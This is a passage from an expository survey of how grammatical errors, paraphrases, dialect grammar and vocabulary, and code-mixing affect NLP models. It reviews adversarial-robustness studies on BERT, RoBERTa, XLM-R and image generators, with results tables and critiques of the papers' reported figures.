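Morpheus chooses the form of each word that harms the model most, so its sentences may not resemble anything a learner would write. *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (Yin, Long et al., 2020) instead uses mistakes that learners have made. They come from NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from essays by students at the National University of Singapore, in which about 6% of the words are wrong. Each faulty sentence is paired with a correction that differs in only a few places, so a program can extract the errors by comparing the two. For example, one correction changes "after he growing up" to "after he grows up".

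### Confusion sets

A confusion set is a list of words that writers mix up, and the attack uses it as its candidate set. Yin and colleagues build confusion sets for eight common types of error. The examples below are invented changes to "The player will probably train in the evening because he wants a new contract."

| Error type | Confusion set | Alternatives per word | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
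| Article | "a", "an", "the" or nothing | 3 | he wants new contract |
| Preposition | 29 words such as "in" and "at", or nothing | 29 | train at the evening |
| Linking word | 17 words such as "because" and "although", or nothing | 17 | although he wants |
| Noun number | Singular or plural | 1 | a new contracts |
| Subject–verb agreement | Present-tense verb with or without "-s" | 1 | he want |
| Verb form | Present, past, progressive or perfect | 3 | he wanting |
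| Word choice | Ten synonyms | 10 | he desires |
| Word order | An adverb trades places with a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb | 1 | probably will train |

For articles, prepositions and linking words, Yin and colleagues weight each alternative by how often it replaces the original word in NUCLE. For the other five error types, they use the NUCLE essays to set how often an error occurs, but not which wrong word appears. The wrong words come from general rules or, for word choice, from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. This matters most for word choice, because learners also confuse words that look or sound alike, and a list of synonyms contains few of those.

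### Sampled errors and searched errors

Yin and colleagues insert the errors in two ways. The first is a blind attack that imitates the average case. It draws an error type according to its frequency in NUCLE, picks a random place in the sentence where that error is possible, and draws a replacement from the confusion set.

The second way queries the model to find the worst errors. There are three versions:

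- Greedy search deletes each word in turn to see how far the probability of the correct answer falls. It then goes through the words from most to least important, keeping the most damaging error at each.
- Beam search follows the same order but keeps the five most damaging versions of the sentence at each step.
- Genetic search starts with 60 versions, each with one random error. It combines pairs of versions, favouring the more damaging ones, and adds a new random error to each result. The number of rounds is at most 23% of the sentence length, so a 20-word sentence gets four.

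The targets were BERT, RoBERTa, a recurrent network with ELMo embeddings, and InferSent, an older sentence encoder. No attack could change more than 15% of the words. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent on two tasks: deciding whether two news sentences are paraphrases and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Model | Paraphrase, sampled | Paraphrase, greedy | Paraphrase, genetic | Reviews, sampled | Reviews, greedy | Reviews, genetic |
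| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InferSent | 6.5 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 5.8 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| ELMo | 10.0 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 3.7 | 31.3 | 59.0 | 4.7 | 33.5 | 58.5 |
| RoBERTa | 3.0 | 20.5 | 38.9 | 3.5 | 31.1 | 56.4 |

Across all the classification tasks, sampled errors succeeded on about 2% to 10% of inputs and changed 13% to 15% of the words. The searches succeeded far more often, averaging about 39%, and changed only roughly 7% to 10% of the words. Yin and colleagues report an average success rate of 29% for the searches, but their published figures give that average only if the sampled errors are included.

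Beam search was barely better than greedy search, but genetic search was often nearly twice as effective. Beam and greedy search both rank the words once, by deletion, and then work down the list, so the ranking may limit them more than the number of versions they keep. Genetic search was too slow for the two largest tasks, so the published rates there probably understate what a better search would achieve.

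The same gap affects named entity recognition, in which a model labels the names of people, places and organisations. The attack changed only the words around the names. According to the paper's text, the largest loss was 18.33 points of F1, but this is the result of beam search on ELMo. The paper's table shows that genetic search caused larger losses of 39.78 points for ELMo, 38.83 for BERT and 35.11 for RoBERTa.

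On average, InferSent was the most fragile model, followed by ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa. ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa stayed in that order when Yin and colleagues compared them only on inputs that all the models had answered correctly. They suggest that RoBERTa benefits from its larger training set, though they did not test this. Its advantage also depends on the search method, since genetic search fooled all four models at nearly the same rate on film reviews.

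The sampled errors better indicate how well these models would handle a learner's writing, but even they probably overstate the problem, because they changed more than twice the share of words that are wrong in NUCLE. On the other hand, the eight error types exclude misspellings and errors that span several words, and NUCLE's writers were students at an English-speaking university, not beginners.

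### How much of the attack is grammatical

Yin and colleagues conclude that word choice is the most harmful type of error because it appeared most often in successful greedy attacks. On the inference task, it accounted for 1,129 of the 2,606 edits in successful attacks on BERT, or 43%. Agreement errors were second with 538, and word-order errors were last with 62. For BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, word-choice errors made up between 39% and 50% of the edits.

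These edits replace words with WordNet synonyms, so much of this grammatical attack is really word replacement. In one film review, changing "lots of fun" to "lots of merriment" changed the model's prediction, although the new sentence is grammatical. Counting how often each type of edit is chosen also favours types with more opportunities to be used. Nearly every noun, verb, adjective and adverb has synonyms, and the search can try up to ten of them. Prepositions have more alternatives, but a sentence contains fewer prepositions, and changing one usually affects the meaning less.

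Agreement errors are a more convincing sign of grammatical weakness. A present-tense verb has only one alternative of this type, yet these errors made up about a fifth of the search's edits against BERT on the inference task. Changing a noun between singular and plural is a similar edit, usually adding or removing an "-s", but it made up only 5%. Running the search with one error type at a time and reporting the success rate of each would give a cleaner comparison, but Yin and colleagues did not do this.

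WordNet also lists synonyms for senses of a word that don't fit the sentence. One attack changed "looking for the fern flower" to "seem at the fern flower". The model had to decide whether the sentence answered a question about which flower people seek on Midsummer's Eve, and the edited sentence arguably didn't.

To check how often the alterations changed the correct answer, two of the researchers labelled 200 examples that had fooled BERT, in both their original and altered forms. They gave both forms the same label in 87.5% of the inference examples and 88% of the film reviews. Some disagreement is normal, since annotators of the original inference data agreed only about 92% of the time. Still, the correct answer may have changed in up to an eighth of the attacks counted as successful, and independent judges who had not seen the originals might have found more changes.

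### Errors that encoders can locate

A model might fail on faulty sentences because its internal representations contain no trace of the error. Yin and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the output of one layer of an encoder while the encoder itself stays fixed. For each error type they took 10,000 sentences, put errors into half of them, and trained the probe to tell faulty sentences from correct ones. The probe represents a sentence as a weighted average

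s = Σ α_j h_j

where h_j is the encoder's vector for word j and α_j is a learned weight. If one of the two words with the largest weights is the error, the probe has located it, even though nobody told it where the errors were during training.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight types. The input embeddings contain no information about context, so they provide a baseline.

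| Encoder | Detection, input embeddings | Detection, best layer | Location, input embeddings | Location, best layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo | 65.8 | 84.3 | 18.7 | 63.3 |
| BERT | 64.7 | 87.8 | 48.6 | 79.3 |
| RoBERTa | 66.0 | 90.4 | 53.4 | 80.3 |

The encoders therefore represent many of the errors that mislead models built on them. Agreement errors are the clearest example. Probes on RoBERTa's best layers detected and located about 96% of them, but they were the second most common type of edit in successful attacks on RoBERTa. One plausible reason is that the models learned their tasks from mostly clean text, where this information was not needed. The evidence is indirect, though, because the probes tested the encoders before fine-tuning and the attacks targeted fine-tuned models.

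Yin and colleagues also tested how an error affects BERT's predictions of the words around it. They took sentence pairs from NUCLE that differ in one word, hid a neighbouring word, and had BERT predict it. When "this group" became "these group", the probability of "group" fell by 0.41, while the probabilities of the other nearby words fell by less than 0.1. In general, probabilities fell most for the words next to an error, especially a noun after a wrong article and the words just before a verb with an agreement error.

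Yin and colleagues ran the greedy attack on training examples from the paraphrase task, added a small number of the altered examples to the training data, and retrained BERT. Its accuracy on an altered test set rose from 46% to 82%, and its accuracy on clean text hardly changed. However, unlike Tan and colleagues with Morpheus, they don't report a new search against the retrained model, so the model may only have learned to handle the errors that were chosen to fool the original.

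### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

A grammar checker can repair many of these errors before the model processes the text, but it won't change a grammatically correct sentence that has an unusual structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting et al., 2018) generates such sentences with a network that rewrites text to fit a requested grammatical pattern.

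They describe the pattern by a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and each phrase into smaller ones. A template consists of the top two levels of the tree. For "She drove home", it is S → NP VP, a sentence made of a noun phrase and a verb phrase. The method works as follows:

1. Take a collection of more than 50 million sentence pairs, each made of an English sentence and a machine translation of its Czech counterpart back into English. The two usually mean the same but are often built differently.
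2. Parse the sentences automatically.
3. Train a network to produce the second sentence of a pair, given the first sentence and the parse of the second.
4. Train another network to expand a template into a full parse, so that the user only has to choose a template.

Iyyer and colleagues draw ten templates at random from the twenty most common, without using the model's answers to choose them. They generate a paraphrase from each template and discard any that differ too much from the original. They count an example as broken if the model answers the original correctly but gets at least one paraphrase wrong. The comparison method translates each sentence into Czech and back and uses the ten most probable results.

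| Task | Method | Examples broken | Same label according to crowd workers | Broken after training on paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Controlled paraphrase | 41.8% | 77.1% | 31.4% |
| | Back-translation | 20.2% | 68.1% | 20.0% |
| Inference | Controlled paraphrase | 33.8% | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| | Back-translation | 20.4% | 81.0% | 11.2% |

One successful paraphrase changed "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" to "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The words are almost the same and the sentiment is just as negative, so the error is the model's. Back-translation mostly replaced words and kept the structure, which suggests that the changes in structure caused the extra damage.

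Other paraphrases lost part of the content, so the attack isolates the effect of sentence structure less well than its design suggests. A review that began "moody, heartbreaking" lost both words. Crowd workers gave almost a quarter of the altered examples a different label from the original. In a separate test on ordinary sentences, workers rated 62% of the network's outputs as grammatical paraphrases, 19% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% as not paraphrases.

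Training on the paraphrases barely changed accuracy on clean text. But the target was a type of recurrent network that BERT soon replaced, and Iyyer and colleagues note that the improvement applies only to the templates they used.

### Sentence patterns that suggest a subject

A newer explanation of why structure matters comes from Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. They use "template" for a frequent sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. If a template τ is much more common in a subject area d than in the training data as a whole, so that

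P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

then a model can learn to infer the subject from the pattern and pay less attention to the words. Their example is a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, since the model keeps its answer although a person would no longer give it.

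To study this under control, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model in three sizes, on 21,606 statements of fact from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a film, had its own template. They then asked the model to complete statements that used either the right template or the template of another subject. These are the scores of the largest version, with 13 billion parameters:

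| Wording | Right template | Template of another subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their antonyms made no difference, so the model evidently made little use of the stated relationship between the two things. But random words reduced the score to 0.13, so the question about Paris is an extreme case in this experiment.

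The drop under another subject's template is also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues used vague wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid revealing the subject. That left the template as one of the few clues to which fact would complete the statement. A person who saw a place name followed by this phrase couldn't tell whether to supply a country, a continent or something else. The experiment shows that models learn to rely on sentence patterns when other clues are scarce, but not how much they do so when the words make the question clear.

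Shaib and colleagues also tested released models on tasks from FlanV2, a public set of training instructions. On sentiment classification, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with synonym versions of templates from the right domain and 0.36 with those from another domain. However, the researchers assigned a template to the right domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. A template that worked once is more likely to work again when reworded, so this way of assigning templates produces some of the gap by itself.

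The samples also seem to have been very small, since GPT-4o mini's four scores with templates from the right domain (1.00, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.88) are all multiples of one eighth when rounded to two decimal places. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they don't know whether these models were trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models.

### Learner errors in prompts for generative models

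No one seems to have published a search like Yin and colleagues' against a current generative model. Recent tests use simulated learner English but don't choose the errors for their effect, so they are closer to the sampled condition. Their results differ widely.

Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, added errors to the translation instructions but not to the text being translated. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Misspellings lowered the translation scores, but awkward phrasing, such as "Make this text in" followed by the name of a language, had little effect. For one of the four instructions, awkward phrasing was even associated with better translations. In FLUKE, which altered the text to be classified, changes in phrasing did more harm than misspellings.

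Many of the lower scores came from unwanted additions to the output, such as an explanation of the translation, rather than from mistranslation. A person could ignore these additions, but a program might not. The choice of instruction affected the scores more than most realistic errors did. Some models produced valid translations even when the instruction was illegible, apparently because the language names and the source text were enough to identify the task.

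The losses are much larger when the question itself is in learner English. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) tests models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% correctly in standard English, 73.7% in English with features typical of French speakers, and 68.8% in English with features typical of Arabic speakers. Typos alone, at the highest rate tested, lowered the score only to 80.8%. DeepSeek 3.2 showed a similar pattern.

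If these figures reflect real learners, the harm is serious, and using a strong model doesn't prevent it. But exam questions often depend on a precise term or condition, and a rewrite that makes it vague can make the original answer wrong or impossible to work out. Testing people on the same rewritten questions would help show how much of the 12 to 17 point loss is due to the model.

A third test separates grammar from other features of learner English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a language model to translate real Chinese prompts for writing tasks into English at set levels of proficiency. Each prompt had a separate level from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They gave 5,000 of the prompts to 34 open models, and another language model rated the responses on a five-point scale.

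A one-point improvement in a single feature of a prompt was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality, compared with about 0.21 for a tenfold increase in model size. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and grammar. When Zhou and colleagues compared prompts with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse responses. The models rarely copied spelling or grammatical errors, but their responses tended to be poorly organised or limited in vocabulary when the prompts were.

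These results suggest that grammatical errors alone account for a small part of the disadvantage in this kind of task. The link with content is less surprising, since a prompt with vague or missing details gives the model less information in any language. The judge's scores are also rough, with a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, and no learner wrote any of the English prompts.

### Rewording without errors

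*Same Meaning, Different Scores* provides the best recent comparison of changes that keep a sentence grammatical. It compares synonyms with structural changes, which turn active sentences into passive ones or move a clause or question word while keeping the vocabulary as far as possible. On MMLU, synonyms changed Mistral Large's score by 9.4 points and structural changes by 2.0. Synonyms also had more effect on most measures for questions about Wikipedia passages and a medical test, though the differences were smaller. This fits the large share of word-choice edits in the attacks on BERT, but it may also be because exam questions contain technical terms that have no exact synonyms.

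Most other tests change words and structure together. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing science questions lowered the accuracy of two seven-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some wrong answers became right, so the share of answers that changed was larger than the net drop in accuracy. *RoParQ* (2025) measures how much a model's accuracy varies between versions of the same questions. Larger models were usually more consistent, but every group tested showed some inconsistency.

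Rewording also affects models that grade the output of other models. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares a judge model's verdicts under different versions of its instructions and finds low agreement. The paper calls these versions syntactic variants, but on average they share only 38% of their combined vocabulary, and some differ in the role they assign to the judge or the output format they request. The low agreement is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to check whether an altered text keeps its meaning, because the verdict may depend on how the instructions are written.

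## Dialect features and mixed languages

In African American Vernacular English, "She studying" usually means she is studying now, while "She be studying" means she studies regularly. A grammar checker that treats both as errors might change each to "She is studying", which loses the second sentence's sense of regularity. Unlike a learner's error, a dialect form follows the grammar the writer intends to use. *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) defines a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together in a group's writing or speech.

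A robustness test built on errors measures whether a model can recover what the writer meant to write, but a dialect sentence contains no error to undo, so a dialect test measures whether the model has learned the dialect's rules. The correct answer is the one a speaker of the dialect would give, and only speakers can confirm that a test sentence is genuine. Ziems and colleagues want a system's performance to stay the same when the dialect changes, so the important figure is the average performance gap between standard and dialect text, which a worst-case search such as Morpheus does not measure.

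### Dialect grammar as a set of rules

Multi-VALUE is a program that rewrites standard American English in any of 50 English dialects. It implements 189 of the 235 grammatical features that 87 linguists recorded in eWAVE, an atlas of English varieties. It covers only dialects that share most of their vocabulary with standard English and that speakers of standard English can understand, so it leaves out creoles.

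Each rule matches a grammatical structure, using automatic labels for parts of speech and for the relations between words. For example, Colloquial Singapore English can form a passive with "give". To turn "The cake was eaten by the dog" into "The cake give the dog eat", the program finds the subject of the passive verb, adds "give", moves "the dog" before the verb, and puts the verb in its base form.

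Here is an invented sentence passing through three rules that Multi-VALUE uses for African American Vernacular English:

| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Standard sentence | You are the first people to notice there is a mistake. |
| "Y'all" replaces plural "you" | Y'all are the first people to notice there is a mistake. |
| "Be" disappears before a noun phrase | Y'all the first people to notice there is a mistake. |
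| "It" replaces "there" | Y'all the first people to notice it's a mistake. |

A reader who knows only standard English would take the last sentence to mean that something already mentioned is a mistake, but a speaker of the dialect can also take it to mean that a mistake exists.

The program never queries the model being tested. It applies a feature every time if eWAVE lists it as obligatory in the dialect, 60% of the time if it is neither pervasive nor rare, and 30% of the time if it is rare. Researchers can also switch on one rule at a time to measure each rule's effect.

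Ziems and colleagues recruited 72 speakers of ten dialects and used a grammar quiz to check that each spoke the dialect they claimed. The speakers compared about 19,000 standard sentences with their dialect versions and marked any change that looked ungrammatical. Only 92 of the 189 rules had enough examples to score. By majority vote, all 92 were right more than 81% of the time, and 74 were right more than 95% of the time. Twenty-nine of the speakers spoke Chicano English, but only one spoke urban African American Vernacular English, and none spoke Singapore English.

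Accurate rules can still produce a faulty sentence when many apply at once. If each change is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a sentence with eight changes has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of being entirely right. When speakers checked altered questions from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, they accepted 82.7% of those in Chicano English but only 66.1% of those in Indian English, which has more dialect features per sentence. They corrected or removed the faulty changes to produce a cleaner test set.

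*EnDive* (2025) prompts GPT-4o with three example translations for each dialect instead of using fixed rules. This may produce more natural text, but the researcher no longer controls which features change.

### How dialect grammar affects answers

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions in six dialects, leaving the answer options and any supporting passages in standard English. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google), SciQ (science exams) and MMLU. Pan and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which all date from 2024 or earlier.

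The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini, which scored 87.7% on BoolQ, 97.7% on SciQ and 71.5% on MMLU in standard English. The first three columns of figures show the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the last two show the attack success rate.

| Dialect | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | BoolQ answers lost | MMLU answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicano | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 1.3% | 2.6% |
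| Appalachian | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Southern U.S. | −1.8 | −0.5 | −1.3 | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| African American Vernacular | −1.8 | −0.7 | −1.8 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Indian | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.6 | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Singapore | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 | 7.6% | 11.2% |

The losses are consistent but small. The share of correct answers lost makes them look larger because it ignores questions that the model got right only in dialect. On MMLU in Singapore English, GPT-4o mini lost about 8 points from answers that became wrong and gained about 5 from answers that became right. Pan and colleagues report reductions in accuracy of up to 20%, but losses of that size occur only for Gemma on MMLU, where its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both standard and Singapore English. That is close enough to the 25% expected from guessing that many answers would probably change after any rewording. Rewording the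 questions to a similar extent within standard English would show how much of the loss is due to dialect.

One large drop in the paper comes mostly from comparing different sets of questions. GPT-4o mini scored 65.4% on MMLU in Chicano English, 6.1 points below its score in standard English. But the Chicano English score covers only the 6,772 questions that the dialect rules altered, while the standard English score covers all 11,672. On those 6,772 questions, the model scored about 66.5% in standard English, so the drop was about 1.1 points.

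To separate the effects of different kinds of grammar, Pan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 535,239 answers. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the regression estimates

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

where each x for grammar is 1 if the question contains a change from that category. They write that 12 of 13 categories had a significant negative effect, but their published table lists 12 categories, of which 11 are significant. The exception is complementation, which covers clauses that serve as a subject or object (p = 0.117).

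The significant coefficients range from −0.036 for adverbs and prepositions to −0.193 for adverbial clauses. If a model would otherwise be right 80% of the time, these lower its accuracy to 79.4% and 76.7%, respectively. Using GPT-4o mini instead of Gemma has a much larger coefficient, 1.20. With half a million answers, even very small effects become significant. The p-values are probably also too low, because the same questions recur across models and dialects.

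Tests of single rules are easier to interpret. These are some of the significant drops, measured only on questions to which the rule applies:

| Rule | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It" replaces "there" | −3.1 | 1,629 |
| "Can or not?" at the end of a question | −3.0 | 3,759 |
| Passive with "give" | −2.7 | 895 |
| A prepositional phrase moves to the front | −1.8 | 14,760 |
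| "Y'all" replaces "you" | −1.3 | 1,377 |
| Prepositions disappear | −1.2 | 28,036 |
| "Be" disappears before a noun phrase | −1.0 | 5,911 |
| Plural endings disappear | −0.3 | 16,804 |

The most harmful rule can make a sentence look like standard English with a different meaning. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" to "is there a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", but answered "yes" when the rule changed "is there" to "is it".

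Pan and colleagues found that in the American dialects, each of three rules ("it" for "there", "y'all", and the missing "be") alone accounted for 64% to 85% of the loss among questions that the rule applied to and that the model had first answered correctly. They conclude that these rules explain most of the loss in several dialects, but "it" for "there" applies to about 5% of all the questions, so it can't explain most of the loss across a whole dialect.

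Some of the measured effect of "y'all" may also come from misuse of the rule. eWAVE describes this feature as a plural pronoun, but the program changed "What should you use to protect your eyes from chemicals?" to "What should y'all use". Here "you" means people in general, and many speakers would probably leave it alone. However, Pan and colleagues cite research that found larger losses on African American Vernacular English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's version, so the synthetic text may understate the losses overall.

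### Dialect words and image generators

Dialects differ in vocabulary as well as grammar. *DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) tested image and video generators on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks". Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that both prompts meant the same thing and that the dialect version was unambiguous. This requirement removed 35.9% of the candidate prompts.

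Zhou and colleagues directly compared the effects of grammatical changes and word replacements on 300 prompts. They applied Multi-VALUE's grammatical changes for African American Vernacular English and, separately, replaced words. An automatic score measured how well each generated image matched the standard prompt. The table shows the relative decrease in this score.

| Image generator | Grammar | Words | Both |
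| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E Mini | 1.2% | 31.4% | 32.2% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.7% | 25.4% | 26.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% | 23.3% | 25.1% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of grammar to the systems' text encoders, which they say act much like a bag of words, representing which words occur but little of how they fit together. If so, the small loss isn't evidence that the generators can process dialect grammar, because they would also miss grammatical differences that matter. Image prompts are also a weak test of grammar, since "a big and fresh fish" and "a fish big and fresh" describe the same picture.

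The effect of a dialect word seems to depend on how often the encoder saw it in training. Across the full benchmark, British words usually lowered the score of image generators by less than 10%, while Chicano and Indian English words often lowered it by more than 40% in short prompts. In LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned images, the British word accounted for an average of 37% of the uses of each word pair, compared with 1% for Chicano English and 3% for Indian English. Longer prompts reduced the losses, presumably because the other words helped identify the unfamiliar one.

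Having a language model translate the prompt into standard English helped only a little, partly because the model treated dialect words as errors. It changed "a photo of the matha" to "a photo of the math", although "matha" is Indian English for a monastery. It also changed a prompt about a Singaporean student "feeling blur", meaning confused, to one about "a blurry guy".

Zhou and colleagues got better results by retraining the text encoder on pairs of prompts. If π is the encoder in training, π₀ is a fixed copy of the original, and p_d and p_s are the dialect and standard prompts, the main part of the training loss is

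1 − cos(π(p_d), π₀(p_s))

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so this moves the dialect prompt's embedding towards that of its standard counterpart. Two further terms preserve the encoder's handling of standard English, including words such as "whip" that have a different meaning in dialect. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average score on dialect prompts rose from 57.8 to 77.7, almost the same as its original score of 77.9 on standard prompts. But if the same dialect words occur in both the training and test prompts, the gain shows only that the encoder can learn a list of words.

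### Whether models treat dialect as noise

A model might do badly on dialect simply because the text is unfamiliar, in which case random noise would have the same effect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested this explanation for social judgements rather than accuracy. They showed ten language models passages with the same content by two writers, one in standard German and the other in one of seven dialects. The models then assigned each of ten adjectives, such as "scholarly" or "illiterate", to one of the writers.

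The bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit the opposite trait, minus 1. If the dialect writer gets four "uneducated" adjectives and one "educated" one, and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 0 means no bias. GPT-5 Mini scored the maximum of 1.0 for "uneducated".

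For comparison, Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passage with a noisy copy of the standard one, altering each word with 50% probability. They changed a letter or inserted, deleted or replaced a whole word. The models were more biased against dialect than against noise on every trait except friendliness. The difference was significant for all models on "careless" and "rural", and for most models on the other traits.

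This suggests that the models recognise dialect as more than faulty German, but Bui and colleagues did not adjust the noise to be as unfamiliar as the dialects. The seven dialects include Low German and North Frisian, which many linguists class as separate languages, so part of the difference may come from their greater distance from standard German. Stronger evidence comes from a version of the test without dialect text, in which labelling a writer as someone who writes in dialect usually produced more bias than showing the dialect itself. A model could therefore answer a dialect speaker's questions accurately and still judge the speaker unfairly.

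### Code-mixing attacks

People in multilingual communities often mix languages within a sentence. XNLI, a multilingual benchmark for natural language inference, doesn't test this because each of its examples is in a single language. *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (Tan and Joty, 2021) presents two black-box attacks that replace parts of an example with translations.

The word-level attack takes its candidates from bilingual dictionaries. Many words have several translations, so it uses a translation of the whole example to find the right one. Suppose the sentence is "She sat on the bank of the river" and the other language is German. The dictionary lists "Bank" for the financial institution and "Ufer" for the side of a river. A German translation of the sentence contains "Ufer", so the attack can choose that word over "Bank".

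The phrase-level attack matches each part of the sentence with the corresponding part of its translation and takes the matching phrases as candidates, so it needs no dictionary. If "of the river" aligns with "des Flusses", the result could be "She sat on the bank des Flusses". The German phrase already has the correct ending, which a dictionary entry would not supply.

As with Morpheus, trying every combination is impractical. If each of ten words has one translation in each of three other languages, the sentence has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. A single greedy pass would need about 40 queries.

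The target was the large version of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The phrase-level attack cut its average accuracy on XNLI from 79.85% to 8.18%, a success rate of 89.75%. Accuracy can fall this far below the 33% expected from guessing because the search tries several versions of each sentence and succeeds if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that guessed afresh each time would get three versions in a row right only 4% of the time. The final score therefore shows that a harmful mixture nearly always exists, but it doesn't measure how well XLM-R understands the mixtures that people write.

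People who mix languages have habits about which languages they combine and where they switch, but a search for the most damaging mixture does not necessarily follow them. Checking that the correct label is unchanged requires readers who know every language in the sentence. Tan and Joty also propose a form of adversarial training on code-mixed text that improves the model's accuracy and takes no more steps than the original training.

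### Continued pre-training on perturbed text

Instead of repeating adversarial training for each task, developers can train a finished language model further on general text, which is called continued pre-training. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang tested whether perturbing this text helps with dialects.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on web text in standard German, Italian and Arabic under five conditions:

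- Clean text had no perturbations.
- Character noise inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters, with at most one edit per word. It affected about a quarter of words on average.
- Phonological noise imitated regular sound differences between a standard language and its dialects.
- Alternative splitting kept the spelling but made the tokenizer divide words into different pieces.
- Piece replacement exchanged up to 5% of the tokenizer's pieces for random ones.

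Srivastava and Chiang then froze the model and, using only standard text, trained small classifiers on its internal representations. They tested the classifiers on real dialect text for nine combinations of language and task, such as identifying the intent of a request in German. The table shows the average gain in points over the original model, calculated from the published scores.

| Training text | German | Italian | Arabic | All |
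| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Character noise | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Phonological noise | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Alternative splitting | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Piece replacement | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The paper attributes gains in 43 of 45 comparisons, averaging 3.0 points, to perturbation, but nine of the 45 used clean text. More training on the standard language produced about two-thirds as much gain as character noise, and none of the other perturbations beat clean text on average. Character noise was the best method in six of the nine combinations and did not harm performance on the standard languages overall.

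Training on character noise had a large advantage over training on clean text for German dialects, a small one for Italian dialects and none for Arabic dialects. This fits the fact that the German dialects tested differ from the standard mainly in spelling, while the Arabic ones also differ considerably in vocabulary and word forms. For example, the original model classified the South Tyrolean request "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah" ("set an alarm for 10 in the morning") as a restaurant booking. After training on character noise, it recognised a request for an alarm. Random misspellings would presumably help less with a dialect that differs mainly in grammar.

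To investigate the mechanism, Srivastava and Chiang measured how similarly the model represents a standard sentence and its dialect version. For German, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.783 to 0.852 after training on clean text and to 0.902 after training on text with character noise. With character noise, dialects whose similarity rose more also had larger gains on the tasks (r = 0.81), but the gains did not correlate with how well the model predicted text in general (r = 0.01). With clean text, the gains correlated modestly with better prediction (r = 0.38) and not significantly with similarity.

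Character noise thus seems to teach the model to ignore differences in spelling, while clean text makes it a better model of the language. The evidence is only correlational, and the p-value reported for the correlation of 0.81 implies about 11 data points. Arabic dialects already had a similarity of 0.989 before training, which left little room for improvement. The correlation may therefore partly reflect a difference between German and Arabic rather than a relation among dialects of the same language.

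A smaller test on Qwen2 7B gave similar results on some tasks. Character noise raised its accuracy on German dialect requests from 61.9% to 70.3%, compared with 63.5% for clean text. But it slightly lowered scores for recognising names in German and Arabic dialects. Neither experiment tested whether the models write better answers to dialect users.

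## Attacks in other languages and writing systems

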